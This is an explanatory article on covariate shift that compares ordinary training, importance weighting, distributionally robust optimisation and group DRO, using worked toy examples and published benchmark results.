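# Training on Simulated Covariate Shifts Compared with Distributionally Robust and Group-Robust Optimisation

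## Covariate shift and why training on the average loss can fail under it

Supervised learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input X (such as a photograph or a patient's test results) with a label Y (the animal in the photograph or the patient's diagnosis). The model then predicts labels for unlabelled inputs. Classical theory assumes that these new inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, but in practice they often don't. For example, a developer may train a diagnostic model on patients from a few hospitals and then sell it to other hospitals. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of the inputs (also called covariates) changes but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same.

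Covariate shift can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Distributionally robust optimisation, group-robust optimisation and training on simulated covariate shifts all try to limit this drop without knowing the shift in advance. Each method changes the objective used in ordinary training.

### Ordinary training and the kinds of shift

The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a loss function ℓ that measures how bad a prediction is. From the models f that the developer allows, ERM picks the one with the smallest average loss:

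minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The average training loss is an estimate of the expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute because nobody has data on all of it. The average weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the training data, and this weighting causes many of the failures under covariate shift.

An environment is a dataset or distribution that comes from, or is treated as coming from, one set of conditions, such as one hospital's patients or one year's loan applications. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. An input in the support can be so rare that a real dataset contains few or no examples of it.

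Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, where a drawing of a cat should still be labelled a cat. Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input calls for a different prediction. The textbook calls this concept shift and illustrates it with American names for soft drinks, which vary by region.

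Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. During a flu epidemic more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. P(Y|X) usually changes too, since a given cough is now more likely to mean flu. Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups within the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts that arose in practice. On one of them, a model that classifies land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on the share of images from each region.

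These categories overlap. The University of Pennsylvania's course notes, *distribution shift*, treat changes over groups or over time as a mostly separate way of classifying shifts, which seems right. A change in group proportions is a covariate shift if every group follows the same P(Y|X) or if the input reveals which group it came from. Otherwise, it alters P(Y|X) and is a conditional shift. Papers also differ on what to call a shift to groups that are absent from training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts it as a type of subpopulation shift, whereas Koh and colleagues call it domain generalisation.

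### When covariate shift does no harm

If a model has learned P(Y|X) correctly at every input, no covariate shift can make another model preferable. Tian (2024) gives a short proof for log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. At any input x, the expected loss of a rival model minus that of the true P(Y|X) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of the difference between distributions that is never negative. Its average over any input distribution is therefore never negative either, so the true P(Y|X) has the lowest risk whatever P(X) is. Its loss may still rise after a shift if the new inputs have noisy labels.

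Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) state the condition more generally in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*. A model "pointwise dominates" the other allowed models if none of them has a lower expected loss at any x. That model is then best under any input distribution. They add that this condition almost never holds on real data.

### Where the harm comes from

One reason ERM can fail under covariate shift is that the allowed models are too simple. Wen and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a cubic curve over the interval from −1.5 to 2.5. No line fits the whole curve, so the line ERM produces depends on where the training inputs lie. If the later inputs concentrate between −0.5 and 0.5, a quite different line would fit much better. The harm also depends on how far the best model is from the true curve. In another of their examples, the best line stays within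 a small distance ε of the curve everywhere on the interval, so no shift within the interval can do much damage.

This dependence on the inputs is a useful diagnostic. As Wen and colleagues recount, White showed in 1981 that if the model class contains the truth, reweighting the training examples does not change the fitted model in the limit of large samples. So if the fit does change, the model is too simple. White created covariate shifts to test a model, whereas training on simulated environments uses them to fit one.

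Modern neural networks are not simple models, and researchers disagree about how far that solves the problem. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that very large models come close to containing the truth. For parametric models that do contain it, they prove that plain maximum likelihood (ERM with log-loss) on the training data is optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no algorithm has a better worst-case error rate. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that flexible models can also be wrong, for example when every allowed function is continuous and the true one has a jump. They prove that kernel ridge regression, a flexible method of curve fitting, converges under ordinary training to the best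 approximation for the training inputs, which may be a poor one for the test inputs. They also agree that greater capacity brings a model closer to the case where the shift is harmless. Larger models therefore reduce this source of harm but are not guaranteed to remove it.

Even when the model class is right, covariate shift can increase the amount of training data needed. The error bound of Ge and colleagues is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions, which measure how much a typical example from each reveals about the model's parameters. Suppose a regression model has one parameter for each of two kinds of input, the labels are equally noisy for both, and 90% of the training inputs are of the first kind.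 The trace is 2 if the target has the same mix, but rises to 0.1/0.9 + 0.9/0.1, or about 9.1, if the target reverses it. The model then needs roughly four and a half times as many training examples for the same guarantee.

Real datasets are often more imbalanced than nine to one. Yang and colleagues list the size of the smallest group in several common benchmarks. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with altered backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it has 506 of 167,093.

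### Spurious features from biased inputs alone

In the remaining case, some inputs are missing from the training data altogether. A spurious feature is a property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data but not in general, like the green pasture in most photographs of cows. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, argue that a bias in the inputs is enough for such features to do harm, even if P(Y|X) stays the same.

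They compare the training distribution with an "ideal" one that covers all combinations equally, including cows in deserts and camels in pastures. P(Y|X) is the same in both for every input the training distribution covers. They consider the minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary of X that keeps everything X reveals about Y. They prove that, on the training distribution, the summary learned from the training data is a function of the ideal summary, so it contains no additional information. It follows that if the two distributions have the same support, the training summary is also the ideal one, and the shift does no harm.

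When the training support is smaller, the theorem covers only the inputs that appear in training. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass and nothing else does, "cow" and "grass" carry the same information and either would work as the summary, but the two differ on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

The theorem allows for spurious features but doesn't show that ERM learns them. For evidence that it does, Zhou and colleagues rely on an experiment with artificial data. A small recurrent neural network had to predict a digit from a sequence of three to six chunks of letters, each with a number before it and a number after it. Each chunk contributed the second number minus the first, or zero if that was negative. The correct answer was the last digit of the total.

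In one version, the last chunk of every training sequence had a larger second number than first. The network scored 99.93% on test sequences with this pattern and 14.68% on sequences where the last chunk broke it, although the correct rule was the same for every chunk. In the other version, each training sequence contained a chunk with a special string of letters, and that chunk's contribution always equalled the answer. The network scored 100% on sequences with the special chunk and 10.26% on ordinary ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

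The network had learned the shortcut and ignored the general rule, even though P(Y|X) never changed. The test is extreme because the shortcut had no exceptions in training, whereas real data usually contain a few. Those exceptions may make the supports match, in which case the corollary applies. But the corollary concerns whole distributions rather than samples, and 56 images of a rare group may not be enough to rule out a shortcut.

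### An example with two inputs

A much smaller example isolates the effect of a model that is too simple, and makes the methods easy to compare. The input is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The label is 0 for A and 1 for B. The model may output only a single number c, whatever the input, and the loss is squared error. The loss is therefore c² on A and (1 − c)² on B, and ERM minimises

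0.9c² + 0.1(1 − c)²

Setting the derivative, 1.8c − 0.2(1 − c), to zero gives c = 0.1. The loss is then 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B, for an average of 0.09. The average is low even though the prediction for B is nearly as wrong as it could be.

If the share of B changes to s, the expected loss of the ERM solution becomes 0.01 + 0.8s, which is 0.41 when A and B are equally common and 0.81 when only B remains. A model that could output a different number for each input would have zero loss for every s. Inputs and labels correspond one to one, so a change in s is a covariate shift, a label shift and a subpopulation shift at once. The example has no sampling error or missing inputs, so it can't illustrate the harm they cause.

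### Importance weighting, and why it needs a known target

If the developer knows which inputs the model will meet, there is a standard correction. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed weighting each training example by the ratio of the target density to the training density at its input. Writing p(x) for the training density and q(x) for the target density, importance weighting solves

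minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Multiplying p(x) by w(x) gives q(x), and P(Y|X) is the same in both distributions, so the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss. In the example, if the target has B with probability 0.3, the weight is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for A and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for B. The weighted objective is then 0.7c² + 0.3(1 − c)², which is smallest at c = 0.3. The target loss falls from 0.25 under the ERM solution to 0.21, the lowest possible with a single number.

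Shimodaira showed that these weights are best in large samples when the model is misspecified, that uniform weights are best when it is correct, and that weights in between are best in moderate samples. A compromise helps because these weights increase variance. An input that is rare in training but common in the target gets a very large weight, so a handful of examples can dominate the fit. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the extremes. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how noisy the labels are.

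Weighting also requires the target's support to lie inside the training support. Where q(x) is positive and p(x) is zero, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is infinite and there is no training example to weight. Weighting could not have fixed Zhou and colleagues' network, because no training sequence broke the pattern.

The larger obstacle is that developers rarely know the target density q, though they can estimate the density ratio if they have a sample of unlabelled target inputs. Dive into Deep Learning describes a simple method that trains a logistic regression to distinguish target inputs from training inputs and converts its output into weights, preferably with a cap. Without such a sample, developers have no data from which to estimate the ratio. Wen and colleagues describe clinicians who deploy a prognostic model with only a vague idea of how their patients differ from the training population,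 perhaps in age or in the ratio of men to women.

Because the target distribution is unknown, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution. Group DRO minimises the worst loss over groups the developer specifies in advance. Training on simulated covariate shifts involves building several environments from the available data, each with its own input distribution, and seeking a model that performs about equally well in all of them.

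## Distributionally robust optimisation over nearby distributions

DRO takes its worst case over a set of distributions called the uncertainty set, U. Its objective is

minimise over f: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here E_Q is the expectation over examples drawn from the distribution Q. If the test distribution is in U, the model's expected loss on it can't exceed this worst case. There is no guarantee for distributions outside U, so most of the debate about DRO concerns which distributions U should contain.

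*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should buy knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early uncertainty sets contained every distribution with given moments, such as a mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these moments, so the sets always included implausible ones. From 2013 onwards, researchers instead built sets of all distributions within an adjustable radius of the observed data. At radius zero, the set contains only the training distribution, so DRO reduces to ERM.

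### What the main uncertainty sets contain

One way to measure distance is a φ-divergence, E_P[φ(q/p)], where p and q are the densities of the training distribution P and the candidate Q, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. A divergence ball contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most ρ. On a dataset, this means giving each training example a weight wᵢ and solving

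minimise over f: max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the weights are non-negative, average one, and have an average φ(wᵢ) of at most ρ. The maximisation gives the largest weights to the examples with the largest losses. The ball therefore contains reweighted versions of the training data and nothing else. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to something that P rules out, so no radius is large enough to reach an input outside the training support.

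A second set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the training population. Formally, it contains each Q for which P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′ for some other distribution Q′, which is the same as capping every weight at 1/α. The worst case over this set is the average loss on the worst-off fraction α. Finance has a name for this quantity, conditional value at risk (CVaR), and a convenient formula:

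CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

The best η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, so only examples with a loss above η affect the model. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is attractive when groups matter but are unrecorded. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the population, CVaR_α is at least as large as the worst group's loss, so a low CVaR guarantees a low loss for every group. The distributions in this set can't extend beyond the training support either.

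A Wasserstein ball around a dataset can include distributions with inputs that never occurred in training. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving probability, given a cost c(z, z′) for moving it from z to z′. According to *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021), the ball includes every version of the dataset in which the examples have moved within a limit on overall movement. Because moved examples can land on new inputs, researchers also use these balls to make new training examples. A small ball allows small changes to many examples or large changes to a few.

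### The two-input example

In the earlier example with inputs A and B, B makes up 10% of the training data and the model outputs a single number c. A subpopulation of at least α can include all of B, so B's share of it can be as high as 0.1/α. As long as c is below 0.5, B has the larger loss, and the worst case is the subpopulation with the most B. Writing s for that share, DRO minimises (1 − s)c² + s(1 − c)², which is smallest at c = s. Hence

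c = 0.1/α, for α between 0.2 and 1

With α = 1, the solution is c = 0.1, the same as ERM. With α = 1/3, it is c = 0.3, which is also the importance-weighted solution for a target with 30% B. With α = 0.2, it is c = 0.5, where A and B both have a loss of 0.25. Enlarging the set further does not change the solution, because any c above 0.5 would give A a higher loss than B.

| α | c | Loss at 10% B | Loss at 30% B | Loss at 50% B | Loss at 100% B |
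|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A chi-squared ball produces the same solutions as CVaR. A distribution in which B has share s has a divergence of (s − 0.1)²/0.09 from the training distribution, so a ball of radius ρ allows shares up to 0.1 + 0.3√ρ, and c equals this maximum share until it reaches 0.5 at a radius of about 1.8. With only two inputs, the two sets are different ways of specifying the largest share of B. They differ when there are many inputs, because CVaR caps each weight, whereas a chi-squared ball limits the average squared deviation of the weights.

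### Joint and marginal sets

The sets so far are joint, meaning that they contain distributions over both inputs and labels. A joint set can reweight examples by their labels as well as their inputs, so it allows more than covariate shift. Suppose that every patient has the same recorded input and 30% have a disease. No covariate shift is possible, and the best prediction under squared error is 0.3. But a joint set of subpopulations with α = 0.6 includes one in which half the patients are ill, so DRO predicts 0.5. This is sensible if the disease may become more common among such patients, which would be a conditional shift. If the labels vary only by chance, the higher prediction only protects against an unlucky draw of labels.

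Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, restrict the worst case to shifts in the covariates. Their marginal DRO solves

minimise over f: max over Q of E_{X∼Q}[ E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X] ]

where Q now ranges over subpopulations of the inputs that make up at least a fraction α, and P(Y|X) stays fixed. The inner expectation is the average loss at a given input over all the labels it might have. The worst case is the CVaR of this average, whereas joint DRO takes the CVaR of the individual losses. The joint worst case is never lower than the marginal one, and the two coincide if the input determines the label.

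A regression problem in the same paper shows the difference. The model is a line through the origin, fitted with absolute loss, and the true relationship is Y = |X|. About 85% of the inputs are positive and have noisy labels, while the other 15% are negative and have noiseless labels. ERM fits the positive side with a slope of 1, which gives a loss of 1 on the negative side and about 0.8 on the positive side. Joint DRO gives more weight to high-loss points, but these are mostly noisy points on the positive side, so it also fits the negative side poorly. Marginal DRO averages out the noise, and its slope is a compromise between the two sides.

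Wasserstein balls also have a marginal version, which sets the distance between different labels to infinity so that moved inputs keep their labels. The result is a covariate shift only if the true rule would give the new inputs the same labels. In the two-input example, such a ball can't turn any of A into B, and since the model outputs c for every input, DRO returns the ERM solution for every radius. This version protects against changes to the inputs but not against changes in their proportions.

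Marginal DRO is hard to estimate because it needs the average loss at each input, and most datasets have one label per input. If several annotators have labelled each example, their labels can simply be averaged, and Duchi and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs or of labels per input, whichever is smaller. Without repeated labels, they rewrite the problem using a function h(X) between 0 and 1 that selects which inputs belong to the worst subpopulation:

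E[max(E[ℓ|X] − η, 0)] = max over h of E[h(X)(ℓ − η)]

When every training input is unique, an unrestricted h can pick out individual examples with high losses, and the method becomes joint DRO again. The method therefore requires h to take similar values at nearby inputs, so that a noisy label has little effect unless its neighbours also have high losses. A smoothness constant L controls how much h can vary between inputs. Setting L = 0 gives ERM, and letting L grow without limit gives joint DRO. The final estimator also replaces the average excess over η with a power mean, which gives an upper bound on the original objective. In the paper's preferred version, the error bound shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of covariates. With ten covariates, halving the bound would take about 2,000 times as much data.

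In simulations with 50 covariates, marginal DRO had a lower loss on the worst 5% of inputs than ERM or joint DRO once there were more than 1,000 training examples. On a task of predicting how similar people judge two words to be, ERM's predictions were close to random on about 5% of the test set. Joint DRO cut this error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further. Marginal DRO also did best when models trained to predict wine quality on 1,500 red wines were tested on white wines, although its guarantee doesn't cover this case because white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones.

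The results were more modest on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether convicted people will reoffend. Duchi and colleagues split the test data in seven ways, for example by sex or age, and measured the error on the worse side of each split. ERM's error was between 37.5% and 37.9% on six splits and 44.6% on the split by youth. Joint DRO had a higher error than ERM on all seven, by 4.0 to 10.9 percentage points in one version. The better version of marginal DRO reduced ERM's error by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits and made no clear difference on the seventh. Marginal DRO looks like the better choice when only the inputs shift, but its advantage here is mostly over joint DRO rather than ERM.

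Duchi and colleagues offer a method between marginal and joint DRO for cases where P(Y|X) may also shift, perhaps because income affects reoffending and nobody recorded it. The developer sets a limit δ on how much the unrecorded variable can change the expected loss at any input. A limit of zero gives marginal DRO, and a very large one gives joint DRO.

### Sets that are too small or too large

A common complaint is that a small set leaves out the real shift, while a set large enough to include it also includes shifts that could never happen. Judging by the table above, leaving out the real shift is less serious than it sounds. A developer who chose α = 1/3 allowed for at most 30% B. If the real share is 50%, the guarantee no longer applies, but the loss is 0.29, compared with 0.41 for ERM. Including impossible shifts is a bigger problem. With α = 0.2, the model predicts 0.5 for everything,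 and its loss is almost three times ERM's if no shift occurs.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) complain in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* that Wasserstein balls with many covariates are "overwhelmingly large". In their example, the label depends on a covariate S, and a second covariate V equals k times the label plus noise. The training set has 180 examples with k = 1 and 20 with k = −0.1, and at test time k ranges from −2 to 2. ERM relies heavily on V and fails when k changes. Wasserstein DRO treats S and V alike, so it shrinks both coefficients as the radius grows. Its error then varies less across environments but stays well above ERM's average error.

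Their remedy, Stable Adversarial Learning, learns the shape of the ball. It measures the squared distance between inputs x and x′ as Σⱼ aⱼ²(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)², where each covariate j has its own weight aⱼ ≥ 1. A large weight makes changes to a covariate add more to the distance, so the worst case changes that covariate little. The method alternates between training the model on the worst case and adjusting the weights. The weight step minimises the average loss over several training environments plus a balancing penalty, which is a multiple of the largest gap in loss between any two environments. Covariates with a stable relationship to the label should end up with large weights, and Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting ball lies inside the ordinary one. In the example with S and V, the coefficient of V shrank and that of S barely changed.

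In a larger simulation of the same kind, with five stable and five unstable covariates, the error in the test environment that differed most from training was 0.824 for ERM, 1.165 for ordinary Wasserstein DRO and 0.458 for Stable Adversarial Learning. Liu and colleagues also trained models of house prices on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested them on houses built up to 2015. Stable Adversarial Learning had the lowest average error, though ordinary Wasserstein DRO beat it on the two oldest periods. On pictures of digits whose colour predicted the label in training and the opposite label in testing, Stable Adversarial Learning scored 57%, against 8.5% for ERM and 48% for Wasserstein DRO. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the method avoided relying on colour but learned little about the digits.

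These results are stronger evidence for the criticism of ordinary Wasserstein balls than for the proposed remedy. Learning the weights requires at least two training environments in which the unstable relationships visibly differ, and the simulations provide them. The simulations also go beyond covariate shift, because changing k alters P(Y|X).

### Outliers

DRO gives the most weight to the examples with the highest losses, and many of these may be mislabelled. Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, where CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM and fluctuated widely during training. Over five rounds, they removed the 1,000 training examples (out of 5,049) with the highest loss under ERM, and both DRO methods became accurate and stable. This alone is weak evidence, since removing hard examples also removes correctly labelled ones and would make any method look steadier. In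 a more direct test, they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which made ERM slightly worse and both DRO methods much worse.

Their solution, DORO, assumes that a fraction ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. In each batch, it sorts the examples by loss, discards the top fraction ε and applies the DRO objective to the rest. For example, with ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and a batch of 1,000, the CVaR version discards the ten examples with the highest loss and trains on the next 99.

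Besides COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues used two large datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to tell whether the hair is blond. CivilComments has 269,038 training comments, and the task is to tell whether a comment is toxic. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, along with the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

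| Method | COMPAS, average / worst | CelebA, average / worst | CivilComments, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

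DORO improved the worst-group accuracy of both kinds of DRO on all three datasets. The largest gain over ERM was on CelebA, where the CVaR version raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points but lowered average accuracy by two. On the other two datasets, the gains over ERM were 0.3 to 3.4 points, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals overlap.

One reservation is that a rare group can look just like a set of outliers. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, the best ε was 0.5%, and worst-group accuracy fell when ε was much larger. The other is that the results in the table depend on knowing the groups. The training algorithm doesn't use them, but Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose α, ε and when to stop training, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

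### When DRO returns the same classifier as ERM

Classifiers are usually judged by 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that under this loss, ranking models by their worst-case error over a joint divergence ball gives the same order as ERM, provided the worst-case error is below 100%. All mistakes have the same loss, so the worst case moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the resulting error depends only on the original error rate. For the CVaR set, a model with error rate e has a worst-case error of e/α, or 1 if that is smaller. With α = 0.2, error rates of 10% and 12% become 50% and 60%, which leaves the order unchanged.

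The two-input example behaves the same way. As α falls from 1 towards 0.2, c rises from 0.1 towards 0.5, but a classifier that rounds c to the nearest label still predicts 0 for both A and B. Marginal DRO does no better because the input determines the label, so the joint and marginal worst cases coincide.

Developers rarely train on 0–1 loss because it is hard to optimise. They use smooth substitutes such as the logistic loss, and Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems about these. If the model can represent any function and the true distribution is known, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. Under covariate shift, that classifier remains optimal within the support. For restricted models and finite data, Hu and colleagues show that any point where the gradient of the DRO objective is zero is also such a point for ERM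 with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors. A steeper loss can produce a different classifier, but it also makes training more sensitive to outliers and need not improve the 0–1 loss under a shift.

The CelebA results are consistent with this. Even without DORO, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points, so DRO can change a classifier considerably in practice. But Zhai and colleagues selected their models by worst-group accuracy. Selecting by worst-case 0–1 loss over a joint ball would have been the same as selecting by average accuracy, which favours ERM.

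Hu and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty set needs structure. They propose that the developer sort the training examples into groups and let the worst case reweight only whole groups, so that it can no longer single out the model's mistakes. They compared this with ERM and an ordinary KL ball, using linear models on eight datasets with the classes as groups and on four with subcategories of the classes as groups. The ordinary ball had a higher average error than ERM in all twelve comparisons. Under the worst reweighting of the groups, the grouped version had the lowest error in eleven comparisons and tied with ERM in the twelfth. On census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the error under the worst reweighting was 30.4% for both ERM and the ordinary ball and 19.1% for the grouped version. Without any shift, the grouped version's error was 18.7%, compared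 with 15.3% for ERM.

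## Group DRO and the worst case over named groups

Group DRO also reweights whole groups, but it puts no limit on how far their proportions can change. The developer divides the training data into m groups with distributions P₁, …, P_m. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of these groups, including mixtures that consist of a single group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how to train large neural networks on this objective:

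minimise over f: max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The maximum only has to be taken over individual groups, because the loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of their losses and can't exceed the largest of them. Training requires a group label for every example, but the trained model doesn't need one to make predictions.

In the two-input example, let A and B be the groups. The worst group loss is the larger of c² and (1 − c)², which is smallest at c = 0.5. CVaR with α = 0.2 gives the same solution, but group DRO has no α to choose, and its solution would still be c = 0.5 if B made up 1% or 40% of the training data.

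### The algorithm

The simplest way to minimise the worst group's loss is to find the worst group at each step and train on it alone. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues worked this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group g a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group g at random and draw an example from it.
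2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model's parameters θ with a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

Suppose the model starts at the ERM solution, c = 0.1, with equal weights, and that both groups update at once with η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.1. The losses are 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B, so A's weight grows by a factor of 1.01 and B's by a factor of 2.25. After normalisation, B's weight is 0.69. The weighted gradient is 2(0.31)(0.1) − 2(0.69)(0.9), or about −1.18, which moves c to 0.22. B's weight keeps growing while B has the larger loss. Once c passes 0.5, A has the larger loss and weight shifts back towards A. c then oscillates by shrinking amounts before settling at 0.5.

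For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over T steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T, so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. The bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. The time for each pass over the data differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

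### The least favourable mixture

If a share s of the data comes from B, the best single number is c = s, and its expected loss is s(1 − s). This loss is highest at s = 0.5, so an equal mixture of A and B is the hardest one when c is chosen with the mixture known in advance. It is called the least favourable mixture, and ERM on it gives c = 0.5, which is also the group DRO solution.

A proof by Sagawa and colleagues explains the match. If the loss is convex, and the sets of allowed parameters and distributions are convex and compact, the uncertainty set contains a distribution for which the DRO solution also minimises the ordinary expected loss. Under these conditions, group DRO amounts to finding one simulated environment and training on it. In the example, that environment gives each A a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each B a weight of 5. A developer usually can't guess the right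 weights, and working them out is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. Equal shares are right here only because A and B are equally hard to predict.

The equivalence can fail for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem with two data points and one parameter, in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for minimising a weighted average of the two losses, whatever the weights.

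Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove the weaker result that at any local minimum of a group DRO problem with differentiable losses, the gradient of the expected loss on some mixture of the groups is zero. In the example, the gradients at c = 0.5 are 1 for A and −1 for B, which cancel in an equal mixture. When losses are not convex, a zero gradient may mark a maximum of the mixture's loss, and ERM on that mixture would then move away from the DRO solution.

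Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters much in practice. Algorithms of the kind described above also find a DRO solution only if it is a local minimum of the mixture's loss, so they miss the same solutions as reweighting. Large networks rarely encounter such cases, since the loss surface along their training path is nearly flat except in a few directions, where it curves upwards. The counterexample is therefore a poor argument for preferring group DRO to a well-chosen reweighting, although this flatness has been observed rather than proved.

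Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, stress that although each DRO problem has its own equivalent data distribution, problems such as bias can't be reduced to finding a single "unbiased" dataset. A developer who names different groups will generally get a different mixture.

### Experiments on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which some property of the input is correlated with the label. Each combination of property and label forms a group.

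In Waterbirds, the label is waterbird or landbird and the property is a water or land background. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the label is blond or dark hair, the property is gender, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the label is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The property is whether a negation word such as "never" appears, because contradictions often contain one. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs that contain a negation word and in which the second sentence follows from the first.

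They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on the pictures and BERT, a language model, on the sentences, each under three regimes. The standard regime ran until the networks fitted almost all the training data. The second used an ℓ₂ penalty, which discourages large parameters, at 1,000 to 10,000 times its default strength. The third stopped after a few passes over the data. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

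| Dataset and regime | ERM, average / worst | Group DRO, average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
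| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Under the standard regime, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say DRO brings no improvement in this regime, although it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points. With a strong penalty or early stopping, group DRO did far better than ERM. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

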